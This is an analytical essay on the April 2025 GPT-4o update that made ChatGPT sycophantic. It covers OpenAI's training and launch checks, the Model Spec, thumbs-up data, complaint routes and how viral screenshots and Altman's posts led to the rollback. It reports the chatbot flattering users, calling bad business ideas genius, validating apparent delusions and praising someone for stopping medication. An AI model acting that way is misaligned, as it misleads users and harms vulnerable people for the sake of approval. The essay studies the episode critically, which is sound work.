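# Viral screenshots and executive replies as a way to contest ChatGPT's behavior

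## How ChatGPT's behavior is set and what it means to contest it

The American company OpenAI runs the chatbot ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used it each week in April 2025. Most of them got the same default model, GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users noticeably more than the previous one. This behavior is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Users objected, mainly by posting screenshots of the chatbot's replies on X and Reddit. The press covered the screenshots, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman responded on X, and the company began withdrawing the version on 28 April.

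Contesting an AI system means objecting to its behavior to the people who control it, in order to get an answer, a change or a remedy. One way is to post a complaint publicly and get a reply from an executive. Lawsuits and complaints to regulators are more formal, with stated rules on who may complain, to whom, and what must follow. A complaint about ChatGPT's behavior may concern a published text or a large body of data about what users like, and the difference matters a lot to anyone complaining.

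### From base model to release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the April update, describes how OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name and all concerned with personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small training changes that staff had first tested separately.

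Staff start with a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. They fine-tune it on sample answers, some written by people and some by existing models, so that it learns to reply in the same way. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

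A reward signal is a score for some quality of a response. OpenAI's examples were whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them. The company gives these signals different weights, and the weights shape the result as much as the signals do. OpenAI's post contains no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum of two scores, *q* for the quality of the answer and *u* for how much users like it:

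*R* = *w*₁*q* + *w*₂*u*

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model drafts a frank reply (*q* = 0.9, *u* = 0.4) and a gushing one (*q* = 0.5, *u* = 0.9), using invented numbers. With a weight of 0.8 on *q* and 0.2 on *u*, the frank reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.58. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the gushing reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60, and training pushes the model toward it, even though nobody has written a rule in favor of flattery.

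OpenAI then runs offline evaluations, which test the finished candidate on stored questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model to catch problems that automated tests miss. In early 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception or invented facts were used mainly to track progress. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test. It gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their thumbs up and thumbs down, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use with those of other users.

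Someone then has to decide whether to launch, and the checks may disagree. Before the April update, the evaluations and the A/B test looked good, but some hands-on testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and launched the update.

After release, OpenAI can still change ChatGPT's behavior without retraining the model by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. A user's custom instructions and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also affect its replies, so two people using the same model may see different behavior.

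### A norm in a text and a norm in data

OpenAI publishes rules for ChatGPT's behavior in a document called the Model Spec. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI presented the first draft as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and gave the public two weeks to comment. By April 2025 the document had grown into a long list of principles with examples of good and bad replies.

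The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) issued on 11 April, two weeks before the April update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". On factual questions, the substance of an answer should stay the same regardless of how the user phrases the question or what opinion they attach to it. On matters of taste, the model should give constructive criticism and not be "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku that ignores the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, and a reply that praises the poem without mentioning the pattern counts as a violation. The ban on lying also covers kind lies. For example, if a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model may not assure him that she will.

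The rule against sycophancy is a default at what OpenAI calls user level, and a user can switch it off only by an explicit instruction, not by hints from context. A person who got flattery without ever asking for it could therefore put a screenshot beside the Model Spec's text and show the mismatch. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) later gave this as a reason for having the document, arguing that a clear public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. OpenAI wanted readers to be able to "point to text when behavior surprises them".

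However, citing the Spec is of limited use to a user. OpenAI admits in the April 2025 version that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. The 2026 essay describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behavior OpenAI wants but not how training produces it. OpenAI, which writes and interprets the Spec, treats it as a serious bug when training teaches something contrary to the document, but it may fix the mismatch by changing either the model or the document.

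OpenAI also amends the Model Spec often. In February 2025 it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would no longer publish a blog post for every revision. Its *Model Release Notes* record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made a larger revision, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which rearranged the whole document around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this revision dropped most of the rules on style. A user who dislikes a model's manner therefore has fewer rules to cite. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version close to the old one in substance, and quoted a passage that criticizes a model which "optimizes for immediate approval". But he objected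 that OpenAI had treated things like kindness and love of humanity as matters of style and then deleted them.

Norms can also come from preference data, which includes thumbs up, thumbs down, choices between replies, and how people use the product, including whether they come back. In its first post on the April update, OpenAI explained that the Model Spec supplies the principles and signals such as thumbs teach the model how to apply them. This gives the data a lot of influence, because the principle "help the user" is compatible with both frankness and flattery. If flattering replies get more thumbs up, the model learns to treat flattery as helpful.

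A norm of this kind is harder to object to because there is no text to quote. On 27 April 2025, a well-informed user could easily have quoted the Spec's rule against empty praise and attached a screenshot of ChatGPT breaking it. To object to the data, the same user would have had to argue that OpenAI had given too much weight to thumbs, which no outsider could have known. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it disclosed the additional reward signal from thumbs data only on 2 May, after it had withdrawn the version. The use of thumbs data surprised even the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who remarked in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a note on OpenAI's post of the same name, that the company had collected thumbs for a couple of years but had apparently never before used them to influence the model in this way. Users were not told at the time that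 their ratings had this new use.

Two further difficulties come from how the feedback data is used. First, the data is aggregated, so a thumbs-down from a user who dislikes flattery is one vote among millions, and the user can be outvoted without learning that there was a vote. Second, the same kind of data serves both to train the model and to test it. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in an A/B test that counts them, so the test is a poor way to detect objections to flattery.

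A written rule may have no effect on a launch if no test checks whether models follow it. In February 2025, OpenAI began collecting and publishing prompts to test how well its models follow each principle in the Model Spec. Yet in April, when the rule against sycophancy was public, none of its launch checks specifically tracked sycophancy. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe presented a new suite of tests for the Spec in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

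There is still a fair case for using preference data, since it can reflect the wishes of far more people. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec, while hundreds of millions of people can rate a response thumbs up or thumbs down, including those who will never read a long document about model behavior. But the ratings don't let people explain their reasons.

### Feedback and contestation

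When a user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI counts that feedback and may act on the total, but it owes the user nothing. Users who contest ChatGPT's behavior are asking for an answer. The two are easy to confuse because companies call both "feedback". In the release notes for a March 2026 update to a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI credited user feedback on tone and conversational flow. Users influenced that update, but the notes don show whether OpenAI accepted any particular user's objection, or why.

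The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights make a similar distinction. They say companies should have procedures for hearing complaints, and the commentary gives these procedures two functions. They help a company spot patterns in complaints so that it can correct systemic problems, and they let it address individual grievances and repair the harm early. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve only the first function, because users who submit them get no reply.

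The commentary in *Pillar 3*, an edition of the chapter on remedy by Shift, a nonprofit that works on the Principles, defines a grievance as a perceived injustice that evokes a sense of entitlement. That entitlement may rest on law, contract, or "explicit or implicit promises". A complaint about flattery can meet this definition because OpenAI had published a rule against it. The complaint need not allege a human rights violation. For a company's own procedure, any legitimate concern from a person the company may harm is enough.

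In early 2025 an ordinary user of ChatGPT who disliked its behavior had six routes:

- Thumbs: press the button under a reply, and OpenAI adds the press to its data.
- Help center: write to customer support about the problem.
- Feedback on the Model Spec: comment on the rules themselves through a link that OpenAI had put in its February announcement.
- Public post: put a screenshot on X or Reddit and hope that others share it.
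- Regulator: complain to a public authority, for example one responsible for data protection or consumer protection.
- Court: sue OpenAI for breaking the law.

OpenAI had also run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. The company conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. They were opinion research and included no way for an individual to make a complaint.

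### Five questions for judging a route

Thumbs ratings, viral screenshots and lawsuits have so little in common that comparing them requires an outside standard. The most widely accepted one for complaints against companies is Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles. UNDP's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) records that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles on 16 June 2011. The criteria in Principle 31 have some practical basis because they grew out of five pilot projects, which Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* describes.

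Under the official United Nations text, a complaint procedure outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. A procedure run by a company should also be based on engagement and dialogue with the people it is for. Five questions apply most of these criteria to ChatGPT.

| Question | Criteria behind it | What counts |
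|---|---|---|
| Who can use the route, and at what cost? | Accessible, equitable | Awareness of the route, language, money, expertise, fear of reprisal |
| Must anyone answer? | Predictable, legitimate | A known procedure with a time frame for each stage |
| Does the user get reasons? | Transparent, equitable | News of progress, and enough information to argue on fair terms |
| What remedy follows, and for whom? | Rights-compatible, predictable | Apology, compensation, a change in the product, a guarantee against repetition |
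| Do a record and an appeal exist? | Transparent, continuous learning, dialogue | Published cases or statistics, and a decision-maker other than the company |

Some of the questions match Principle 31 only loosely. The principle contains no duty to give reasons, and the closest duty it does contain is to keep the parties informed. It also doesn't mention an appeal. That part of the fifth question comes from the commentary on dialogue. According to the commentary, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone, and an independent third party should give any ruling that is needed.

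The fourth question goes further than its source. Principle 31's only criterion for outcomes is that they accord with human rights, and the United Nations acknowledged in a later report that the Principles list criteria for procedures without explaining what counts as an effective remedy. The forms of remedy in the table come mostly from the commentary on Principle 25. The question includes "for whom" because withdrawing a version of ChatGPT changes the model for everyone who uses it but does nothing for a person who has already acted on its bad advice.

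The five questions hardly cover whether people trust a procedure or whether the company consulted them on its design, though Principle 31 gives weight to both. They also reduce continuous learning to whether a record exists. This omission matters because a company may learn a lot from a wave of angry posts that leaves no orderly record.

The questions also apply Principle 31 beyond its intended scope. It covers procedures outside the courts, while courts fall under Principle 26, which has its own concerns about independence, legal costs and access to lawyers. A wave of screenshots is not a grievance mechanism in the UN sense, because that term means a routine process, and nobody at OpenAI or X had set one up. Asking the same questions about the screenshots is still reasonable, because users turned to them for what such a process is supposed to provide. The United Nations has found that few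 non-state complaint mechanisms work as the Principles intend, so a poor result for public posts would not mean that a complaints office at OpenAI would have done better.

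## Warnings that came before the screenshots, May 2024 to April 2025

By the time OpenAI released the April update, Reddit users had been complaining about ChatGPT's flattery for weeks, and posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot had been growing more common for almost a year. In March, Altman had received a wave of strange, happy emails from users. OpenAI released the update even though some of its own staff had disliked the new version before it came out.

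### A trend in Reddit posts

The earliest of these warnings was statistical, and nobody is known to have calculated it at the time. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) draws on 137,154 posts from the largest Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Reddit posters are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, but the forum is a continuous public record, and OpenAI's usage data is not public.

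The researchers derived topics from the posts instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct each list from a few features, in this case four out of 128. Because the network can use so few features at a time, each one tends to correspond to something recognizable, such as login problems or requests for help. A language model described the features in words. The researchers dropped 42 that were generic, rare, or about images and product releases. They then had the language model label every post for the other 86 and calculated what share of each day's posts had each label.

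To find out when a trend changed, they fitted each feature's share with a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

*λ*(*t*) = *β*₀ + Σ *γ*ⱼ max(0, *t* − *τ*ⱼ)

*λ*(*t*) is the fitted share on day *t*, *β*₀ is the starting level, *τ*ⱼ is the date of release *j*, and *γ*ⱼ is the change in slope from that date on. Each release's term is zero before its date. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the posts and accepted a change in slope only if it appeared in at least half of them.

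Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the forum's posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began rising faster on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two groups overlapped little, with 364 posts carrying both labels out of more than 2,200 about therapy and 2,900 about companionship.

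The bend is weaker evidence about GPT-4o than it looks. The line could bend only at certain dates, and the closest ones to May 2024 were in January and July. Another change that spring, such as OpenAI giving ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations in April, could therefore also have shown up as a bend in May. Dai and colleagues mention this and make no causal claim.

The posts were also not mainly complaints. About 20% of the posts about therapy told a personal story of how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. None of the 86 features was about flattery. The trend therefore shows people turning to ChatGPT for support, but it is little evidence of whether they objected to its manner. It is still relevant to flattery, because someone who asks a chatbot about a breakdown or a divorce has more to lose from empty agreement than someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula.

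### What a monitor would have caught

Dai and colleagues also worked out when a person watching the forum could have noticed the trend. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, tests each day's posts for growth in chosen features. The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets every day that a feature's share of posts is above a threshold, which the researchers set 5% above its earlier average. Each day multiplies the stake by

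1 + *b*(*x* − *μ*₀)

where *x* is the day's share, *μ*₀ is the threshold, and *b* is the size of the bet, fixed before the day's posts come in. If the feature has not really grown, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor therefore raises an alert at 10. Someone who watches three features at once has to wait until a stake reaches 30, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm the same.

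With three features under watch, the alert for emotional reliance on ChatGPT comes on 29 October 2024, six months before the April update. The date depends heavily on what the monitor is watching:

| Feature | Watched alone | One of 3 | One of 10 | One of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 20 Oct 2024 | 29 Oct 2024 | 14 Nov 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 |
| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | 25 Oct 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 | 29 Nov 2024 | 5 Jan 2025 |
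| Medical and psychological advice | 19 Dec 2024 | 19 Feb 2025 | 21 Apr 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| AI consciousness | 1 Feb 2025 | 27 Feb 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | 8 Mar 2025 | 11 Apr 2025 | 4 May 2025 | 29 May 2025 |

The first and last rows use features that the method would have learned by April 2024, and the other three use features from September 2023. An older set, from March 2023, had a feature for ChatGPT as a therapist, but it fit later posts too poorly to ever produce an alert. The researchers also picked the features by hand, knowing which ones had turned out to matter. Without that hindsight, an analyst in October 2024 might have been tracking gratitude toward ChatGPT, received an alert, and seen nothing to worry about.

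An alert that October would also not have been entirely new to OpenAI. In an appendix on who knew what and when, Dai and colleagues point out that the company's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, had a 300-word section on emotional reliance. The section described some testers whose language suggested a bond with the model. In late 2024, newspapers ran stories about chatbots as therapists, mostly based on individual cases. In August 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been tracking this kind of use for "the past year or so".

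*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the fall of 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this doesn't show that heavy use was the cause. OpenAI published the results in March 2025.

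So a lack of information is only part of the explanation. In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of how it decided on launches. It also wrote that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been "a primary focus". PuLSE might have given the researchers a better chart, but the people who approved updates were not required to look at one.

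### Emails from enthusiasts

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior staff and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that this put the new behavior "on our radar as something we should be paying attention to".

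These people had reached the chief executive directly, without needing shares or headlines. But they were delighted with ChatGPT and, unlike whoever complained to the US Federal Trade Commission the same month, asked for nothing, so OpenAI had no objection to accept or reject. If the emails were a warning, the writers did not know they were giving one, and somebody at OpenAI had to recognize it.

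OpenAI also could not easily find out how common such conversations were, because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no change to ChatGPT in response to the emails before the April update, though they say such emails later helped the company understand the problem. Kwon gave his account months afterward, when OpenAI faced wrongful-death lawsuits and had good reason to show that its leaders had been paying attention. But the account is also awkward for OpenAI, because it means its leaders knew something odd was going on a month before the update.

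In a later exchange on X, people disagreed about what such messages meant. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, wrote that after the April update he received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as before, though he called this evidence purely anecdotal. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that it was not clear to him that this was bad. Mowshowitz quotes both in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* and answers that more theories might be harmless if they were as good as the old ones, but that he was confident they were not.

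### Complaints about flattery before the April update

People had also been publicly criticizing the flattery itself. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it added a passage against empty praise in response to earlier criticism that its models were too agreeable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior told The Verge that they wanted it to be less of a "people pleaser". Although the rules had changed, the next version of the model was more agreeable.

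That version came out on 27 March. OpenAI advertised it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, with a clearer style of communication. Its internal name was GG. Reddit users complained in threads with thousands of upvotes that ChatGPT was relentlessly chipper, gave "cheesy" answers, and didn't push back on even the worst ideas. Ars Technica covered the complaints, and *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) summarized them in the trade publication eWeek on 22 April, two days before the April update began to reach users.

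Crouse's article suggests that flattery was a minor subject that week. It is a two-minute read, and about half of it covers a different story, the cost of saying "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT. Altman had answered an X user's question about that cost on 15 April, joking that the tens of millions of dollars were well spent. Crouse had nothing newer from OpenAI on flattery than the February interview. Altman was evidently willing to reply to users on X before the April outcry, but he had not yet had to reply about flattery.

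One reason may be that the change had been gradual. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, called the growing flattery "a steady trend" in One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*. He thought the April update strengthened the trend and made more people notice it. Even before the update, he had found GPT-4o far more flattering than o3, another OpenAI model. When a chatbot gets a little more flattering every few weeks, users struggle to say when it went wrong, and any single reply may look merely friendly. A slow drift is also harder to show in a screenshot than one reply that calls a terrible idea genius.

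The people who complained early were right about the model. After the April update, Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it went back to the March version, which users had complained about on Reddit in early April, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

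### The testers who were overruled

The best-informed objection came from inside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates for the April update and ran A/B tests on a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The winner was a version called HH. According to four employees, test users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Then the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said that it felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

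OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The difference determines whether OpenAI overruled the same objection that users made a few days later or only a vague unease. Both sides have an interest in their version, since the testers would like to have been right and the company looks better if the warning was unclear. Both accounts may be true. OpenAI says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Slack channel could have been part of that discussion without its content entering the formal review.

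The testers had only their judgment to set against a lot of numbers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked good. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was in charge of the update, and by then the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which could have given the testers a number to support their judgment. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

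The A/B test may also have measured the wrong thing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025), guessed that flattering answers win when users compare two replies side by side, but become grating when every reply is flattering. This would explain how the same version could please testers and annoy the public, but not why people in the test also came back more often. Perhaps the people in the test who hated the flattery were outnumbered.

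The testers were in a much better position than the other people who had noticed something. They had used the new version before its release, they knew the Model Spec well, and the people deciding on the launch heard their views. The Reddit users could only react to a finished product, and the email writers had Altman's attention but no complaint. But the testers' objection was confidential, so OpenAI could overrule it without explaining the decision to outsiders, and the public learned of it only after the update had failed.

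Mowshowitz would have given the testers a veto. He argues that if they collectively think something is off, the company should have to find out why and convince them before it launches. The objection is that a few specialists could then block a version that most test users like, for reasons they cannot fully explain. A veto's value depends on how often the testers are right, and OpenAI has described only this one case, in which they were. If they had also felt uneasy about several earlier updates that turned out fine, ignoring them in April would look more reasonable.

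## From screenshot to Altman's reply, 25 to 29 April 2025

The testers had raised their doubts privately, so the first public objections came from users. OpenAI rolled out the April update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Altman first advertised the new personality, then called it annoying, and by Tuesday 29 April OpenAI had withdrawn the update from all free users.

### The five days

On Friday 25 April, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI added a few lines about memory, science and mathematics but published no list of changes, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

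The same day, an X user wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman replied "yeah it glazes too much" and added "will fix". "Glazing" is internet slang for heaping praise on someone. The date comes from *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why*, an article from the business magazine Inc. that The Star reprinted. The word "lately" suggests that the complaint was at least partly about earlier versions, since many people had had access to the new one for only a day.

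Altman therefore conceded the point before the outcry had really begun, in response to one sentence from one user and without a viral screenshot. But he gave no date for a fix and didn't indicate how serious he thought the problem was.

The screenshots spread over the weekend. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025), an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, recorded how many people some of the posts reached:

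| Date | Post | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Altman announces the update | 3.3 million views, 23,000 likes in three days |
| 25 April | Altman: "it glazes too much" | 1.1 million views, 4,000 likes in three days |
| 26 April | X screenshot of a reply beginning "BRO. YES. OH MY GOD." | 7,000 likes in a day |
| 26 April | Reddit screenshot: "Dude. You just said something deep as hell" | 26,000 upvotes in two days |
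| 27 April | Meme of a fawning robot from the film *I, Robot* | 21,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | X screenshot in which ChatGPT praises a user for objecting to praise | 18,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | Altman: "too sycophant-y and annoying" | 1.9 million views, 19,000 likes in a day |

In the last screenshot, a user pointed out the flattery to ChatGPT, which replied that noticing this showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most". Other users looked for ways to stop it, and one on Reddit shared an instruction that people could save in ChatGPT's memory to make it "go cold". By 6:50 on Monday morning, US Eastern time, the jokes had their own page on Know Your Meme.

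Altman posted at greater length on Sunday 27 April, less than 48 hours after announcing the better personality, as Del Valle noted in The Verge (*New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman*). He wrote that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", although it had "some very good parts". He said some fixes would arrive that day and others during the week, and that OpenAI would share what it had learned at some point. He also wrote that the company would eventually need to "offer multiple options" for ChatGPT's personality.

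Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday, Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, gave users a cause on X, which Altman had not done in his post. McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched the version with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found "an antidote". He said GPT-4o should already be "slightly better" and would keep improving over the week. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that the remedy would be enough. He argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a new prompt cannot simply switch it off.

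OpenAI began withdrawing the whole GPT-4o update on the same Monday. Altman posted a notice the next day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduced it in full. Altman wrote that the rollback had started "last night" and was complete for free users, that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today", and that OpenAI was working on "additional fixes to model personality".

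It is hard to say how much of this the posts caused. OpenAI later wrote that it had spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that by Sunday the model was clearly falling short of its expectations. The company might have withdrawn the version even without the posts. But its staff were evidently reading X, and they announced each step there using the same slang as the people complaining.

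### Jokes, invented crises and ordinary use

Many of the posts were tests. Someone typed a message chosen to find out how far the praise would go, and posted the result.

Some users tested ChatGPT with prompts that plainly didn't merit praise. One Reddit user pitched a business selling "shit on a stick". According to the post's title, ChatGPT called the idea genius and said to put $30,000 into it. Willison quoted the reply on his blog as his favorite example. In it, ChatGPT called the product "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and praised the "Personalized Piles". On X, Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked ChatGPT to estimate his IQ and tell him "how manny ppl am i gooder than at thinkin??" It estimated 130 to 145, the low end of which is above about 98% of people, and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop".

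Matt Shumer, another X user, ran a slightly more systematic test, giving GPT-4o worse and worse business ideas until it called one bad. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, one member thought this had taken four tries. Unlike a single outrageous reply, a series like this gives some idea of how bad an idea has to be before GPT-4o stops praising it.

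Other people sent ChatGPT messages describing an invented crisis. The best-known example came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticizes AI companies. In the message, the writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left a family who "made the radio signals come through the walls". ChatGPT thanked the writer for their trust, said "good for you", and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

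The user who claimed to have stopped taking medication had not done so. VentureBeat (2025) called the message an "example prompt" when it covered the post on 28 April, and its follow-up article two days later described the user more plainly as "pretending to espouse paranoid delusions".

A separate post about medication circulated on Reddit. In it, a user said they had told ChatGPT about their decision to stop taking medication and that it had answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, leaves open whether the person had really stopped or was trying out the chatbot.

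The religious examples are also uncertain. In one screenshot on X, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". A Reddit user complained that the new version had accepted them as a prophet sent by God "in less than 6 messages". They were probably experimenting, since they counted the messages, but a post's title is weak evidence. Another X account posted several screenshots of a conversation that it said ended with "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism".

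Complaints from ordinary use were less dramatic. The X user @signulll passed on a message from a sister who doesn't work in technology. She had noticed that ChatGPT was validating everything and ignoring custom instructions, and she was "having a hard time trusting it anymore". The Reddit user DepthHour1669 wrote that ChatGPT had once been good at helping a friend with a relationship, but now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The blogger Tim Urban asked it for feedback on some chapters of a manuscript and reported that he now felt "like Mark Twain".

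These posts are closer to what most people use ChatGPT for, and the first two describe real harms, namely lost trust in the tool and bad advice about a relationship. They are also the worst documented, because the sister and the friend didn't post anything themselves and neither account included the conversation. The medication prompt by @AISafetyMemes, by contrast, came with ChatGPT's complete answer because its author had set up the exchange to show it.

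### How the posts became news

A few well-connected people spread the complaints further. Emmett Shear had been OpenAI's chief executive for about 72 hours in November 2023, during the board's attempt to remove Altman. On the evening of 27 April he wrote on X that companies were giving models a mandate to be "a people pleaser at all costs", and added, "This is dangerous." He attached a screenshot of posts by Parakhin, who had run Microsoft's advertising and web services and was now chief technology officer of the online retail company Shopify. Shear thought flattery was the inevitable result of shaping a chatbot's personality with A/B tests, and he saw it in Microsoft's Copilot too.

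Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reposted a screenshot of DepthHour1669's Reddit complaint on X and wrote, "We don't talk enough about manipulation risks of AI!" VentureBeat then reported both the complaint and Delangue's comment. By then the story of the friend's relationship had passed from the friend to DepthHour1669, then to Delangue, and then to VentureBeat, whose readers could not see what ChatGPT had written.

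VentureBeat's first article consisted almost entirely of such posts, together with the full text of Altman's and McLaughlin's. The Decoder published a short report on the new version on 26 April and updated it on 28, 29 and 30 April, each time after something new from Altman or OpenAI.

Altman's posts made the story much easier to report. Journalists with only screenshots would have had to establish that they were real and typical. Once Altman had agreed that the model flattered people, journalists could skip that work and put his admission in the headline. Futurism ran Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable*. Fortune quoted "annoying" in its headline, and Nolan's article compared the behavior with the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy, which few of the viral posts had done. OpenAI's press office had not replied to her before publication,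 so she had to use Altman's posts in place of a company statement.

Some reporters tested the chatbot themselves. When Al-Sibai asked whether Altman was a sycophant, ChatGPT praised his career. When she asked whether she was one, it replied that her "sharp, critical questions" showed otherwise. The Inc. reporter repeated a question from a viral screenshot in which ChatGPT had told a user they were among the smartest, most interesting and most impressive people it had ever interacted with. The reporter got a weaker compliment, "one of the most interesting people I know", and suggested that OpenAI's first fix might already have taken effect.

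The tone of the headlines changed after OpenAI announced the rollback. The BBC now put "dangerously" next to "sycophantic", and other outlets used the same pair of words. The medication post moved to the front of the story, and it lost some of its qualifications on the way:

- Gerken attributed the reply to the person who had posted it, with the words "they said".
- Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) credited the BBC and wrote that ChatGPT "appeared to" say it was proud.
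- SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) told the exchange as something that had simply happened.
- In the Independent, Griffin (2025), in *ChatGPT cancels latest update after it became 'dangerously sycophantic'*, presented it as a fact, noticed by some users, that ChatGPT would urge people to give up "important medical treatment".

Griffin claims more than the Reddit post supports. In the post, ChatGPT praised one person for a decision they had already made. That is bad, but it isn't the same as encouraging patients in general to give up their treatment.

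### What a screenshot can prove

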